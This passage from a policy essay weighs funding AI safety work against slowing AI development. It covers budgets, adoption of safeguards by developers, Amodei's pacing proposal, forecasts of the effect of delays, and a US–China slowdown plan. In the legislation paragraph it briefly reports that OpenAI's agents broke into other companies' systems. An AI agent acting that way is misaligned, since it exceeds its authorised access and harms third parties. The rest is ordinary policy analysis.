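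Spending on AI itself is much larger. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at up to $200 million, more than Resolution's whole grant. The Institute for Progress estimates that a fund backed only by the largest data centre companies could raise $15 billion to $25 billion over five years for the electricity grid alone. Even the lower figure is more than the government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020.

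Philanthropic spending on AI safety doubled in 2025 and probably tripled in 2026. If Coefficient Giving is right that it lacks staff more than money, matching Warp Speed's 2020 budget immediately would mostly raise salaries. Money could help sooner in areas limited by equipment, such as verification.

Guaranteed purchases play a smaller role in these plans than they did in 2020. The Institute for Progress recommends them for antivirals, and the Department of Energy already acts as a guaranteed customer for new power lines through a $2.5 billion programme. The buyer has to describe the product before it exists, which is possible for an antiviral, a power line or perhaps a tamper-proof chip, but nobody can yet write the specification for an aligned AI.

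### Adoption by AI developers

A finished safeguard does nothing until AI companies use it, just as a vaccine does nothing until people take it. There are far fewer AI developers than the 265 million adults the vaccine campaign had to reach, which should make adoption easier. But each developer matters more, because one company's model without the safeguard could harm everyone, including the customers of companies that adopted it. If five companies each independently have a 90 percent chance of adopting a safeguard, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

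Companies also have to give something up, because tight security slows researchers down and a test that delays a release reduces sales. The 2025 security proposal found that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had promised no specific security measures for comparable models. Those plans may have changed since. The proposal left open the hardest decision, which is whether the government should require the tools, reward their use or leave it to companies.

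Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks competition can spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that the companies then become much more interested in them. There is some recent support for his view. In September 2026 he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators take little of a company's time, though, and a safeguard that delayed its best model by months would be a harder test of his view.

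Legislators could require adoption, but the rules so far mostly concern disclosure. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill under which licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, not only whether it follows its own rules. As drafted, the bill could not force the company to follow the auditors' recommendations.

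Two cheaper ideas come from the vaccine campaign's mistakes. Pfizer's vaccine did not suit most doctors' offices, so designers of safeguards should ask developers early what would fit their systems. The Institute for Progress, for example, wants verification devices that companies can add to hardware they already own and that don't expose trade secrets. The second idea is to pay developers to use safeguards, which might work better than paying outsiders to invent them. The Institute suggests that CAISI subsidise computing for companies' alignment teams and help pay for better monitoring.

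### Slowing AI development

Governments can also gain time by delaying the threat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that contained the promise about evaluators, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with China. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

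Amodei had seen little point in the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023, because models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 they had become good subjects for study. This also answers Hammond, since researchers no longer need a government project to produce models worth worrying about. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the extra time would go to more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

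On 30 November 2026 Amodei added a specific speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. Since the ban covers only capabilities, the company could presumably still use the new model for safety research, so the limit would slow the hazard without slowing the response.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models. The rule would then delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively, if the company kept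 it up.

By contrast, delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. The training run is probably not on the critical path, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the improvements when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the time gained, and he calls its main estimates highly uncertain. Even so, a promise to postpone training may gain much less time than it seems to.

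Even short delays can replace a lot of money. The table uses the earlier invented example, with 12 months of serial work, 24 months of parallel work and an ordinary budget of $100 million.

| Months until the threat arrives | Budget multiple with no delay | With a 2-month delay | With a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No amount is enough | 144 | 4 |
| 15 | 64 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 18 | 16 | 9 | 1.8 |

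With 15 months left, a two-month delay cuts the necessary budget from $6.4 billion to $2.3 billion. The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else from the delay, such as treatments that arrive later. It also assumes somebody is doing the safety work, since a delay is useless without it.

The Institute for Progress proposes moving resources instead of simply stopping work. The government would set thresholds for automated AI research that poses severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing to safety research, to protective technology or to spreading existing AI more widely. This would slow the dangerous research and speed up the response to it with the same resources. Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that advances AI, since work on safety has sped up AI before. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who made the proposal, write in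 *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they do not know whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, partly because a government might regulate badly.

### Plan A and the need for China's agreement

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan's main parts in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments would forbid rapid progress driven by automated research. Developers would publish their training methods and alignment techniques, which would help safety researchers everywhere. Several companies in several countries would stay at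 similar levels of AI capability, and each government could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed.

That last provision addresses an objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, software research would stop around 2030 but companies would keep building data centres. Total computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve much faster than if there had never been a deal. Remote destruction would reduce this danger only if it worked when relations were at their worst. A government that doubted it would work then would do better to limit new chips as well, although safety researchers would have less computing power to use.

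In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty that would stop dangerous research outright. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. In the 2025 version, they also concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections might leak secrets.

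In September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed ready to agree to slow down. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back. Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion, since he wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. He also runs a leading company that was preparing to go public, and leaders tend to gain when everyone slows down. Still, the two governments began a dialogue on AI risks that month, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents.

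### Money, delay or both

The case that money is enough is strongest for engineered pathogens and the security of model files, where the targets are clear. Hammond made the same case for alignment in 2023, arguing that a worldwide crackdown on AI research was implausible and that governments should therefore speed up safety work. Resolution adds some support by claiming that AI is now good enough to help with theory. But in its announcement, Resolution says only that the money would make the race between rigour and danger a "fair(er) fight". More money is enough only if the alignment work that can't be done in parallel takes less time than developers need to build dangerous systems, and nobody has shown that it does.

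Lifland thinks only a long slowdown can make the risk very small. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and, if China insists on racing, resume as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. They disagree mostly about how long alignment will take and whether China would accept a pause, and both questions are open.

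Even if Lifland is right about the time needed, a government still has to spend money first. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. A waiting period that causes a delay of 3.5 to 5 months fits within that lead, but Amodei's extra year or two does not. The institute thinks tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models could, at best, extend the lead to more than two years. Those controls would also give China another reason to distrust an offer to slow down together.

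A ten-year slowdown requires China's agreement, and a reliable agreement requires verification tools that barely 50 people are working on. Without those tools, governments would have to depend on intrusive inspections or on shutting down data centres. Slowing AI development therefore takes time to prepare.
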